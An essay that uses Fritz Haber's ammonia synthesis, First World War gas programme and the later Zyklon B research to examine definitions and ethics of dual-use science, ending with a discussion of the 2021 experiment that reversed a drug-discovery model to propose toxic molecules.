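# Fritz Haber as a parable of dual-use science

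## What Haber did: fertilizer, explosives and poison gas

Fritz Haber (1868–1934) was a German chemist who found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air and later led Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War. Writers on the ethics of science tell his career as a parable of dual use, the potential of knowledge or technology to serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In the shortest version, the chemistry that feeds billions of people was also used to gas soldiers in their trenches.

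The parable merges events that happened years apart, in different factories and through different decisions. Haber did his ammonia work in Karlsruhe, where he taught from 1894 to 1911. He then moved to Berlin as founding director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry, funded by the banker Leopold Koppel. Work on poison gas began there during the First World War. After the war, part of it turned into research on pest control, which led to the insecticide Zyklon B.

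### Ammonia from the air

Plants need nitrogen, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air, because the two atoms in each molecule are bound too tightly. Nitrogen fixation turns this gas into compounds that plants, or explosives makers, can use. Nineteenth-century farmers got much of their extra nitrogen from South American guano and from Chilean saltpetre, a mined nitrate. According to *Fritz Haber, the damned scientist* (Dunikowska and Turko, 2011), the British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that Europe lived partly on American and Russian grain, which those countries would soon need for themselves, and that the deposits of nitrate and guano were nearly exhausted. Crookes concluded that chemists would have to take nitrogen from the air.

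Several of the best-known chemists in Europe tried to combine nitrogen directly with hydrogen, and failed. The reaction itself is simple to write down:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways. Ammonia forms and breaks down until the mixture settles into a balance, called equilibrium. Friedrich, in *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty*, divides the problem into two questions: how much ammonia the mixture holds at equilibrium, and how quickly it gets there.

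High pressure favours ammonia because one molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen combine to form only two of ammonia, which take up less room. At a fixed temperature, the gases settle where the ratio p(NH₃)² / [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³] has a fixed value, p being the share of the pressure that each gas contributes. Doubling all three pressures increases the top of the fraction fourfold and the bottom sixteenfold, so more ammonia has to form to restore the ratio. As long as ammonia is scarce, its share of the mixture rises roughly in proportion to the total pressure.

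Heat has the opposite effect. Forming ammonia releases heat, so a hotter mixture contains less ammonia at equilibrium, but nitrogen hardly reacts in the cold. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed, partly solves this problem. It doesn't shift the equilibrium, but it lets the gases approach it fast enough to be useful at a temperature where some ammonia survives. Each pass still yields little, so the last step is to remove the ammonia and recirculate the unused gases.

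Haber developed the process with Robert Le Rossignol, a young English chemist. On 2 July 1909 they showed representatives of the chemical company BASF a laboratory apparatus running at about 550°C and 175 atmospheres, with osmium as the catalyst. One pass produced 8 per cent ammonia, by Friedrich's account, and repeated cycling raised the yield above 90 per cent. At the same temperature but ordinary pressure, one pass would produce less than a tenth of one per cent. Haber gave Le Rossignol 40 per cent of his royalties, a fair measure of how much they shared the work, but only Haber's name stayed attached to it.

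BASF gave Carl Bosch, an engineer-chemist who had started out as a metallurgist, the job of scaling up Haber's bench apparatus for industry. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) listed three problems: obtaining cheap hydrogen and nitrogen, finding a durable catalyst, and building a vessel that would not fail. Osmium was impractical for industrial use because the world's supply came to only a few kilograms. Finding and refining better catalysts took some 20,000 tests. The successful catalyst was iron, which chemists had already tried and given up on. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch and the rest of the team found that small amounts of other substances, particularly aluminium and potassium compounds, made it active and stable.

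The vessel was harder to develop. The first two steel tubes burst after 80 hours because hot hydrogen under pressure had entered the steel and removed its carbon, leaving it brittle. Bosch solved the problem by using two layers. A thin inner lining of soft steel kept the gas in, a strong outer jacket bore the pressure, and holes in the jacket let out the little hydrogen that seeped through the lining before it could do damage. BASF began mass production at Oppau, on the Rhine, in autumn 1913, according to TU Freiberg's *Knowledge creates power*. The Haber–Bosch process now produces 99 per cent of the world's ammonia output of about 180 million tons a year, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*.

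Friedrich estimated in 2019 that Haber's process feeds about half of humanity, which then numbered 7.6 billion. The estimate assumes present habits. People waste some 40 per cent of the food they produce, and Friedrich adds that without this waste and without overeating, natural sources of nitrogen could support about 6 billion people. The number who strictly could not live without the process would then fall from nearly 4 billion to about 1.6 billion, roughly the world's population in 1900. The peaceful use of the process has also done unintended harm. Between 4 and 14 per cent of the fixed nitrogen ends up in food, and much of the rest escapes into soil, water and air, where it reduces biodiversity.

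### From fertilizer to explosives

Saltpetre had always been sold to both farmers and makers of explosives, and before 1914 Germany imported more of it than any other country. When war came, the British navy cut off the supply. Synthetic ammonia could fill the gap because chemists knew how to oxidize it to nitric acid, the starting point for TNT, ammonium nitrate and most other military explosives of the period. The fertilizer process was therefore used mainly for munitions until 1918. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, describes Haber's ammonia as the key source of German nitric acid once saltpetre imports failed.

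Haber advised the War Ministry on raw materials from the first months of the war, and Renn (2017), in *Introduction*, credits him with a key role in negotiating the contracts under which industry built ammonia plants for the army. The plants needed no new science, since they ran the 1909 reaction on Bosch's equipment and passed the ammonia on to a further chemical step.

Max Planck said at a memorial for Haber in 1935 that without the ammonia synthesis, Germany would have lost the war within months for lack of food and ammunition. Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, reach much the same judgment, arguing that saltpetre stocks would have run out and the war would have ended early in a German defeat. Nobody can test this directly, and a desperate government might have rationed fertilizer harder or relied on other, more expensive ways of fixing nitrogen.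 But explosives clearly killed far more people than gas did. Friedrich and James put military deaths in the war at 10 million or more and attribute much of that toll to high explosives, while the usual count for gas is about 90,000. The ammonia synthesis, for which Haber won the Nobel Prize, therefore very probably played a larger part in the killing than his work on gas.

### The gas programme

Haber did not originate the idea of chemical weapons. French troops fired tear gas grenades in August 1914, with so little effect that hardly anyone noticed. In September Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the German Supreme Command, set up a committee on chemical weapons. Its original members included the chemist Walther Nernst, Haber's rival, and Carl Duisberg of the dye company Bayer, but not Haber. After the committee's early irritants failed, Falkenhayn wanted something lethal. Haber, who had joined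 by then, proposed chlorine, partly because his plan would spare the army's scarce shells. Much of the high command found the idea distasteful, and Falkenhayn doubted that it would work.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops under Haber's supervision released at least 150 tons of chlorine against French and British lines. The defenders panicked and the front gave way, but the German command had so little faith in the weapon that it had not brought up reserves to follow through. The Kaiser promoted Haber to captain. His wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, killed herself on the night of the party he gave to celebrate.

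Sources disagree on the number of casualties that day. Friedrich and James write that the attack reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured 5,000. ChemistryViews gives more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured, and Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* gives more than 1,000 dead among the French alone. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, says only that hundreds died and probably thousands were wounded. The figures for the whole war vary even more. Friedrich and James cite a count of 90,000 killed and 1.3 million injured, while Schummer reports an estimate of 300,000 killed and about a million injured, but distrusts it.

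Schummer's reasons for distrusting the casualty figures explain much of the disagreement between them. Later in the war gas came in shells, and a doctor could not easily tell whether the poison or the metal had killed a man. Some victims died days or years afterwards, and others, weakened by gas, died of infections. Hospitals had neither the time nor the knowledge to determine causes of death, and records from the Eastern Front, where few soldiers had masks, are poor. The problem with shells does not apply to the chlorine attack at Ypres, but late deaths and overworked hospitals could have affected the count there. The Allies also lost the ground where many of the victims lay, so they probably had to guess what had happened to the missing.

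After Ypres, Haber committed his institute to war work. According to Schummer, it had fewer than 20 employees in 1914 and close to 2,000 in 1918. From February 1916 it worked almost entirely for the army, which paid its costs, and in 1917 it came under military command. Only about 150 of the staff were scientists, and the largest group of technical workers checked the production of gas masks. Most of the support staff were women, according to Friedrich and James. Across Germany, around 1,000 scientists worked on gas warfare, most of them in industry.

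The gas programme produced little new chemistry. Haber told Allied investigators after the war that chemists had already made and studied all the important poisons before 1914, and that "no systematic progress had been made" since. He had an obvious interest in playing the work down to them. But his colleague Richard Willstätter also told the Allies that the institute's synthetic research had not been very serious, and later historians have rated its scientific value low. The programme spent a great deal of talent and money on choosing among known substances, testing them, and organizing their production and use.

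The British quickly followed Haber's model and used chlorine in their attack at Loos, in northern France, in September 1915, but the wind was so unfavourable that the gas injured many of their own men. The French also built up a gas programme. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of the ammunition fired by German guns, 35 per cent of the French, 25 per cent of the British and 20 per cent of the American. Since both sides had gas and masks, neither gained much from using gas.

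### Where the chlorine came from

Schummer says in passing that Haber suggested using chlorine as a weapon, and calls it "a side-product from his ammonia synthesis". The parable would be neatest if that were so, because the fertilizer and the gas would have come from the same factory as well as the same inventor, and nobody could have made the fertilizer without also accumulating the gas.

Ammonia synthesis does not produce chlorine. In the equation above, nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, and only unused nitrogen and hydrogen are left over. Chlorine could come only from making the hydrogen, since passing an electric current through salt water yields chlorine, hydrogen and an alkali. BASF did use hydrogen from this source at first, and Bosch says in his lecture that there was enough of it for the tests. But he adds that none of the existing ways of making hydrogen was suitable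 for large-scale manufacture, so BASF turned to water gas, which it made from coal without giving off chlorine.

Even in the test period, the dependence ran the opposite way from the one Schummer describes. Chlorine makers had hydrogen to spare. The Griesheim firm, near Frankfurt, opened the world's first industrial plant of this kind in 1890. According to Wagner's history of the company, *Die Chemische Fabrik Griesheim*, it hardly knew what to do with its hydrogen and used it for heating and filling balloons. It sold its chlorine as bleaching powder and had learned to liquefy the gas by about 1900. BASF licensed the method in the 1890s, well over a decade before Haber's demonstration. It wanted the alkali for its synthetic indigo, according to the chapter *Electric Arcs, Cyanamide, Carl Bosch and Fritz Haber*.

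By 1914, chlorine was an ordinary commodity of the German dye and bleach trade. BASF's *Toxic Gas Production During World War I* describes it as a readily available raw material at every chemical company. Friedrich notes that the war gases came mainly from Bayer and that BASF licensed its ammonia process to no other firm until the 1930s. The chief producer of poison gas therefore had no Haber–Bosch plant to take by-products from, and Germany would have had the same chlorine without Haber's work on ammonia. Bosch does not discuss Ypres, and this conclusion rests on the chemistry and the dates, but they leave little doubt.

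Haber's work on ammonia was connected to his work on gas, although chlorine was not a product of the fertilizer process. Ammonia made Haber famous and rich, and put him at the head of an institute with friends in industry and government. The shortage of explosives that made his process valuable also led the army to look for other weapons. If Planck was right, synthetic ammonia also prolonged the war enough for every major army to adopt gas. Moving from ammonia to gas still took a proposal, which Haber made and Falkenhayn accepted.

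### Pest control and Zyklon B

In the last years of the war Haber looked for peacetime uses for his gas organization, and he turned part of it into a centre for pest control. Poisons that killed soldiers could also kill insects, and there was a market for fumigating stores and buildings. This work led to Zyklon B, a cyanide-based insecticide, in 1922. Two decades later the Nazi state used it to murder people in the gas chambers of the Holocaust. Haber, who was of Jewish descent, left Germany after Hitler came to power and died in Basel in 1934, before this happened.

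Sources disagree about how closely Haber was involved in developing Zyklon B. Schummer, who relies on Margit Szöllösi-Janze's biography, writes that the facility developed it under Haber's supervision. Miller and Feltes, in a 2018 chapter on the chemical industry, reject the popular accounts and say that nobody can link Haber's own work directly to the Zyklon agents. They assign responsibility to his employees and above all to Degesch, a company that grew out of his laboratory. Dunikowska and Turko, whom they cite for support, strongly object to linking Haber to Auschwitz because the substance was developed as an insecticide and is still sold as one under another name. That objection concerns Haber's blame rather than who did what in the laboratory.

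The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a director can supervise a project without doing any of the experiments, and both sides agree that Zyklon B came from people and institutions that Haber had brought together. On the evidence they offer, it is reasonable to call him the founder of the research that led to Zyklon B but wrong to call him its inventor. Neither role would make him a party to the genocide, which other people planned and carried out after his death. The case is an unusual example of dual use, since weapons research led to a civilian product that was then used for mass murder.

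### The Nobel Prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Haber the 1918 chemistry prize for the synthesis of ammonia. The Nobel committee had been waiting since 1909 for a suitable candidate in nitrogen fixation, and it based the award on his pre-war achievement. Nobody mentioned gas at the ceremony in June 1920. The academy's president, Åke Ekstrand, came closest to discussing the war in the *Award ceremony speech*, when he said it had taught every country to produce essential commodities at home. He counted saltpetre among the most important of these but did not say why the warring countries had wanted it.

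The choice was risky for a neutral country. The victorious powers had for a time included Haber on a list of 895 alleged war criminals, though they later dropped his name for reasons that remain unclear. Scientists from the Allied countries protested, and some stayed away. The British physicists William Henry Bragg and Lawrence Bragg, father and son, who had won the physics prize for 1915, refused to share the stage with the German laureates. There were five German laureates, including Planck, so the refusal is better evidence of feeling against German science as a whole than of objections to Haber's use of chlorine. Another British laureate, Charles Barkla, attended and praised two of the Germans, Planck and Johannes Stark.

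The critics did not know that in 1919 Germany had begun a secret programme to continue developing and producing chemical weapons, partly on Soviet territory to escape the inspectors. Friedrich reports that Haber was guiding it when he gave his Nobel lecture.

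## The case as a lesson about knowledge that serves both good and harm

The Nobel committee considered Haber's ammonia synthesis separately from his work on poison gas, but writers on arms control and research ethics usually discuss the two together, as a warning that useful knowledge can also do harm. In their view, a chemist's good intentions do little to control how a discovery is used. A cheap way to fix nitrogen helps munitions makers as well as farmers, so they think someone should consider the harmful uses while the research is still going on.

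*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) opens with nitroglycerine, which lowers blood pressure and is also an explosive, and then turns to Haber. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues wrote it at the university ETH Zurich and Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They argue that most research has some aspect that people could misuse, and that risks are easier to reduce the earlier someone considers them. They want everyone from funders to publishers to help reduce them. In their experience, a project's intention is often less of a problem than the researchers' failure to notice what else the work could do.

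That diagnosis suits nitroglycerine, where one substance has both effects, better than it suits Haber. He knew what chlorine would do at Ypres. Brackmann and colleagues mention his prize for ammonia and his later part in turning chlorine and phosgene into weapons, without saying how one led to the other. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* (Dresp-Langley, 2023) uses chemical weapons to illustrate how technology meant to benefit humanity ends up in war, and warns that AI is going the same way. But its account of Haber also goes straight from fertilizer to chlorine, leaving out explosives, the one weapon that came from the beneficial process.

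The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets standards for the field, draws a different lesson from the same chemistry. *Responsible chemistry for a changing world* (Garcia-Martinez, Mahaffy and colleagues, 2026) presents IUPAC's eight guiding principles and illustrates responsible innovation with the Haber–Bosch process, whose benefits for agriculture come with large ecological and energy costs. The example does not involve weapons. A farmer who spreads fertilizer as intended can still pollute a river, so screening out malicious users would not help. IUPAC recommends studying a product's whole life cycle early on and, where the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit, deciding not to pursue or expand the work. It also distinguishes chemical safety, which protects people and the environment from hazardous materials, from chemical security, which keeps chemicals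 from people who would use them to do harm. Nitrogen pollution is a safety problem, while most writers who cite Haber are worried about security.

### Three definitions of dual use

In 2004 the US National Research Council published a study of biotechnology and terrorism, usually called the Fink Report. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) says the report defined dual-use research as research that could be misused to seriously harm people's health, farming, the environment, the economy or a country's security. A US advisory board later used the term "dual-use research of concern" for the part that would be especially harmful if misapplied. The field needed this narrower term because almost any knowledge can serve both good and bad purposes, as Michael Selgelid points out in his introduction to *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, which he edited with Brian Rappert (2013).

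The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines a problem that somebody faces, rather than a type of research. It arises when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has to decide whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or to spread existing knowledge.
2. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable and in morally undesirable ways.
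3. The risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead.

The agent can be a scientist, a journal editor or a government. Because the definition concerns a choice, it depends on the risk at the time and excludes harm that only hindsight reveals.

Seumas Miller, another philosopher, thinks that "good and bad uses" is far too broad a test. It would cover machetes, which farmers use and which killers used in the Rwandan genocide. In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018), he instead calls research or technology dual use if it can serve beneficial purposes and also harmful ones that involve weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or that aim at large-scale harm. In his chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's volume, he adds that a first user must mean well and a second must turn the work to harm, which rules out accidents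 such as Chernobyl. Weapons fall outside the definition because their designers intend harm from the start. Miller and Feltes therefore exclude chemical weapons programmes, even when a state wants the weapons only for defence.

| Haber's work | Fink Report | Douglas | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia for fertilizer and explosives | Yes | Yes, if the risk looked serious in 1909 | Yes |
| Chlorine gas programme | Only if "misapply" covers harm that the researchers intended | Possibly, since weapons projects can qualify | No, because harm was the first purpose |
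| Pest control research | Yes | Doubtful, because the risk of mass murder was hard to foresee | Yes |

Synthetic ammonia best fits Miller's account of dual use. It let blockaded Germany go on making explosives in huge quantities, and although TNT was not new in 1914, Miller counts a change of scale as a new means of harm. But Miller points out that a military purpose isn't always harmful, since an army may be fighting a just war, and many Germans in 1914 believed that theirs was. Calling the shells a misuse of ammonia therefore means judging the German war effort.

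John Forge, in the same volume as Miller's chapter, uses ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bomb makers also use, to distinguish a substance from the knowledge of how to make it. He argues that a government can lock up the substance but not the knowledge. In Haber's case, controlling either would not have kept ammonia out of shells, because Germany's own army wanted the explosives.

The same distinction applies to chlorine. The substance is plainly dual use, and German firms were selling it for bleach long before Ypres. Haber had no part in discovering it or in learning how to produce it. He contributed the programme that made it a weapon, and Miller's definition excludes that programme.

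There is a practical reason to side with Miller, even if the dispute is about words. People review research for dual use to find harmful applications that the researchers overlooked or did not want. A reviewer at Haber's institute in 1915 would have found none, because the army had asked for the harmful application. Still, Miller admits that any definition of dual use is partly a matter of stipulation, and other writers define it differently. Douglas's leading example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, because some of its physicists saw both a good use for their knowledge, in deterring war, and a terrible one. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, a 2025 article, lists mustard gas and the atomic bomb among its cases.

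The institute's protective work is a harder case. Miller and Feltes allow that research on chemical weapons might be dual use if its only aim is, for example, to design protective clothing. A large part of Haber's staff checked gas masks, but those masks also protected the troops who released the gas, so it is difficult to treat this work as a separate, defensive project.

Forge holds that the bad use must be the unintended one, so weapons research that incidentally produces something useful to civilians is not dual use. The step from war gas to fumigation therefore doesn't qualify, but the later step from fumigation to the gas chambers does, because the insecticide had a legitimate purpose that the murderers ignored. Explosive shells and Zyklon B are better examples of dual use in Haber's career than the gas attack at Ypres.

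### Leaving misuse to others

Scientists accused of ignoring misuse often reply that it is somebody else's business. Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism. It holds that researchers may decide what to work on without morally appraising the likely uses of their findings. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Manhattan Project, who said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, then argue about what to do with it. Douglas begins with a presumption against isolationism, because we expect the makers of other tools to think about misuse. For example, a company whose cleaning products can also be used to make illegal drugs ought to consider who is buying them. He then examines several defences of isolationism, and Haber's position in 1909, when he showed his apparatus to BASF, is a good test of them.

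One defence of ignoring misuse is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas is willing to grant this, but it would excuse ignoring misuse only if knowledge were worth more than nearly everything else. Societies should then pay for hospitals and schools only as far as they help science, which few people believe. The defence would do little for Haber anyway, since he was developing an industrial process with a company that meant to sell the product.

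Uncertainty is a more serious defence. Scientists often cannot tell what they will discover, let alone what others will do with it. Douglas replies that a rough forecast is better than none, and that simple rules of thumb take almost no effort. In 1909 such a rule would have worked at once. Haber knew that he was making ammonia, chemists knew how to turn ammonia into nitric acid, and saltpetre merchants had been supplying both farmers and explosives makers for decades. He could not have known that a long war and a naval blockade would make Germany depend on the process five years later.

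Haber could also have said that refusing would change nothing, because someone else would have found the process. Several well-known chemists had already tried. Douglas answers that even a delay can matter, and gives the example of influenza researchers who agreed in January 2012 to pause work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. This reply is strong in Haber's case because mass production began less than a year before the war. If the process had come two years later, Germany would have entered the war without synthetic ammonia and, if Max Planck was right about its importance, would have lost within months. Farmers would have lost little from the delay, since munitions took most of the output until 1918. Without hindsight, though, a delay in 1909 would have looked like two years without a new fertilizer for no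 clear gain.

The defence that Douglas finds most promising is a division of moral labour. A lawyer argues for one client and leaves it to the court system to produce just verdicts overall. Similarly, scientists might pursue the truth while governments or expert bodies assess how people will use it. This would avoid duplicating work and give the assessment to people who know something about security. Douglas sees two difficulties. The arrangement works only if those bodies do their share, and in most fields nobody has been checking research for misuse. Even an ideal arrangement would leave scientists with a duty to check at least briefly where the risk is clear and severe, because such checks are rarely needed, take little effort and could prevent a disaster. Those are the cases that raise a dual-use problem, so the defence does not free scientists from responsibility in them.

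The first difficulty was worse in 1909 than Douglas's general argument suggests. Germany had no body that assessed research for misuse, and any such body would have answered to the government whose army later wanted the explosives. The second difficulty counts less clearly against Haber. The military use of ammonia was obvious, but Germany could already import all the saltpetre it wanted, so synthetic ammonia added danger only if a war cut off that supply. Forge suggests that researchers should justify a dual-use project as if the harmful use were its main purpose, and count in its favour only benefits that prevent harm. Averting the grain shortage that William Crookes had predicted would pass even this strict test. A conscientious Haber could have made the assessment Douglas asks for and would very probably still have gone ahead.

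This weakens the case for oversight less than it might seem to, because review now takes fairly little effort. Holtcamp reports two surveys of American biomedical research. In one, reviewers flagged 2.9 per cent of 3,444 progress summaries as having dual-use potential. In the other, they flagged 1.6 per cent of 734 registration documents as possible research of concern, then cleared them all after a closer look. Reviewing research for misuse therefore need not bring science to a halt, but it might miss dangerous projects. In 1943 the botany student Arthur Galston published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, and military researchers later used it to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp notes that a reviewer would probably have let the thesis through.

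### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The standard example of dual use in AI also involves the Swiss institute Spiez Laboratory, which helps run a conference on how new science affects the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to look for new medicines, prepared a talk on how someone could misuse its technology. The company had a machine-learning model that proposes new molecules, and it normally steered the model away from molecules likely to be toxic. For the talk, its researchers made the model favour toxicity instead.

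Inverting a drug discovery AI to design chemical weapons required a small change, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), and the run took less than six hours. It produced 40,000 candidate molecules, a figure that Suuberg (2022) repeats in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that thousands of others would be more toxic than an established nerve agent. The researchers described the work in Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, with funding from an American public health institute.

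The first reading of Haber fits this case well, though the parallel is with his work on ammonia rather than chlorine. A model can't steer away from poisons unless it can recognize them, so the ability that makes it useful to a drug company also makes it dangerous. Giving Compass, a philanthropy website, summarizes the paper the same way.

The experiment produced a list of structures with a predicted toxicity for each. A prediction can be wrong, and a weapon needs much more than a toxic molecule. Someone has to make the molecule in quantity from materials they can get, and it has to stay stable in storage and spread when released. Brackmann and colleagues add that someone who wanted a chemical weapon would find the known ones easier to produce than anything new. One of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also helped write the paper on the experiment. New molecules might still appeal to a state that wanted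 to avoid detection. The Chemical Weapons Convention would ban them as weapons too, but its inspectors work from lists of known chemicals.

Haber's gas programme had plenty of known poisons to choose from, and most of its effort went into testing, making and using them. A machine that suggests thousands more would have helped him find poisons, which was already easy.

The paper caused alarm in the press and some official interest. The researchers briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, hoped that the paper would be a "springboard for policy development". In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), her university, King's College London, called it a wake-up call for drug companies. The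 experiment used a specialized model from before the release of ChatGPT, so it shows how easily researchers could reverse one such tool in 2021 but provides little evidence about the general-purpose systems that people worry about in 2026.

### Blaming people, and making things easy for them

A month after the paper appeared, Chris Bassil, who was training as a doctor and researcher, published an essay on it with Asimov Press, *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. Bassil thinks it is a mistake to sort molecules into good and evil. The Greek word *pharmakon* meant both medicine and poison. Doctors who examined soldiers exposed to mustard gas found that it had suppressed their bone marrow, which led to treatments for leukaemia and lymphoma. Some of the new nerve agents might therefore turn out to be medicines too. Bassil cites Haber as another mixed legacy, because his work led to both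 the deaths of the gas war and the fertilizer that fed billions.

Bassil doubts that anyone can add up the lives saved and lost, because the totals keep changing and the long-term effects are impossible to trace. The essay borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked whether the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a bad thing, given that the fright it caused may have prevented something worse. Bassil concludes that, since molecules are only arrangements of atoms, the blame belongs to the people who decide how to use them.

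This is surely right about Haber. German factories had held chlorine for years, but it hurt no one on a battlefield until he proposed releasing it and Falkenhayn agreed. But who deserves the blame for an attack is a separate question from how many people could carry one out. A reader makes this reply in a comment under the essay, worrying that many research groups may be building models that others can easily adjust for malicious ends, rather than that one model can suggest stronger poisons. Urbina and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had the same concern. In a passage that the blogger Hasnain quotes, they describe their firm as one very small company among many hundreds using such software, and ask how many of the others have even considered misuse.

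Bassil's argument also overlooks the toolmaker's decision. Miller proposes a "no means to harm" principle, under which one should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm if they would do it given the chance. The principle has exceptions, and it doesn't assign blame to molecules. It applies to people who build and release a model, just as Bassil's conclusion applies to people who use one.

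The argument that harm comes from how people use knowledge, not from the knowledge itself, is weaker when a tool does more of the work. Gas warfare required an army, a chemical industry and a large institute, so many people had a chance to refuse. In 2021, a few researchers at a small company used AI to design potential chemical weapons in an afternoon without needing anyone's permission, but they produced only a list of molecules, not the chemicals themselves.

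## The case as a lesson about scientists who choose weapons work

Haber suggested poison gas as a weapon, supervised its first use at Ypres and then committed his institute to improving it. Nobody misused his research on gas, so some writers treat his career as a lesson about scientists who choose to build weapons, and ask whether loyalty to a country at war can justify that choice.

Accounts differ slightly on how Haber came to weapons work. According to 1914-1918-online, Falkenhayn approached Haber, whereas Friedrich writes of Haber's initiative. Either way, Haber could have refused. Schummer knows of no modern case in which anyone forced a scientist to do weapons research, and Haber had joined the army voluntarily.

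Haber also had something to gain. According to Dunikowska and Turko, the German officer corps was closed to Jews, even those who, like Haber, had become Protestants. They describe his promotion to captain as a dream come true. Friedrich notes that non-Jewish professors usually received the higher rank of major.

### Haber's defence

Haber never denied responsibility for the gas programme, which he regarded as a duty. In August 1914 he wrote to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius that Germany was fighting a just struggle, and that Germans had an "ethical duty" to defeat their enemies with all their strength and win a peace that would last for generations. His motto was "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland". The slogan has a serious argument behind it. Millions of conscripts had no choice about risking their lives, and a chemist who could have helped them but preferred to keep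 his conscience clear would have left them to suffer the consequences.

Haber also expected gas to shorten the war. By early 1915 the armies on the Western Front were stuck in their trenches. Dunikowska and Turko explain that he wanted to shock the enemy into surrendering, which he thought would save lives on both sides. The war went on to kill millions more soldiers, so a weapon that ended it in 1915 would have saved far more people than it killed. Dunikowska and Turko compare his reasoning to the case for dropping atomic bombs on Japan, though Haber meant his weapon for the battlefield and the Americans used theirs on cities.

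When gas failed to end the war, Haber argued that it was more humane than other weapons because it killed fewer people. Officials on the winning side agreed. Benedict Crowell, the American director of munitions, reported in 1919 that gas had caused 20 to 30 per cent of American battle casualties in 1918, but only 3 or 4 per cent of gas casualties died if the troops had masks. By the usual count for the whole war, about one gas casualty in 15 died, compared with nearly one in three of all military casualties. The higher estimate of gas deaths, which Schummer distrusts, would raise the proportion of gas casualties who died to almost one in four.

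Haber left it to the generals to decide whether gas warfare was legal. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases, and the convention of 1907 banned poison altogether. Haber said he had never concerned himself with these rules because they were General Falkenhayn's responsibility, and in 1923 he told a parliamentary committee that any breach was the Supreme Command's fault. He added that the French had used gas first. Both sides found loopholes in the 1899 ban, since the French tear gas was technically a liquid and the Germans released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, not projectiles. But chlorine is a poison, so the Ypres attack clearly broke the 1907 rule.

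The hope of a shorter war is the best of these defences, but it applies only to the first attack. Haber knew that the enemy would soon have gas too, so his plan depended on surprise, and the army wasted the surprise at Ypres. Within weeks he took tens of thousands of chlorine cylinders to the Eastern Front, where, according to Schummer, they killed thousands of Russian soldiers. The Allies had not yet used chlorine, so he could not call this retaliation in kind. In 1917 he took a similar gamble with mustard gas, which Germany used before losing the war. He had urged the high command to use it only if Germany could win before the Allies had their own, because otherwise the situation would become "hopeless".

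Haber later cited the low death rate among gas casualties as evidence that gas was humane, but the rate was low because masks worked, and his own team had been trying to defeat them. It developed arsenic compounds in the form of fine powders that passed through every known filter. These made soldiers tear off their masks, which exposed them to the lethal gas in the same bombardment. If his programme had fully succeeded, the death rate would have been much higher.

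### Schummer's case against weapons research

Schummer rejects all of Haber's defences. He thinks most debates about chemical weapons go wrong by asking whether a particular use was justified. An army uses a weapon at one time and for one purpose, but a scientist who creates a weapon makes it available to anyone who can copy it later.

He begins with utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone. He argues that knowledge of powerful weapons always leaks, through spies or study of the weapon itself. The consequences of the research therefore include every later use by anyone and the deadlier weapons that others develop from it. Even if one use did some good, the harm from the others would outweigh it. He concludes that weapons research is wrong, though he says that people who accept this need not be pacifists.

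Counting every future use makes the total larger but doesn't settle whether it is good or bad. Utilitarians have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A soldier who died from gas might have died from a shell instead, and gas shells did replace many explosive ones. Counting all future harms also means counting all future benefits, including any deterrent effect. Dunikowska and Turko think a balance of fear kept armies from using gas in the Second World War, although Japan did use it in China.

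Schummer replies that deterrence cannot justify weapons research because each side is trying to upset the balance. This is a good answer to a country that is ahead, but a poor one to a country whose enemy already has a new weapon, since more people might die if only the aggressor had it. His argument shows that scientists must think well beyond a weapon's first use, but not that weapons research always does more harm than good.

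The calculation is easier for Haber's programme. Gas did not shorten the war, and every major army adopted it. Schummer also lists later attacks by Italy in Ethiopia and by Iraq on Iranians and Kurds. Any lives gas saved by replacing explosive shells would have to outweigh all of this, unless others would have introduced gas anyway.

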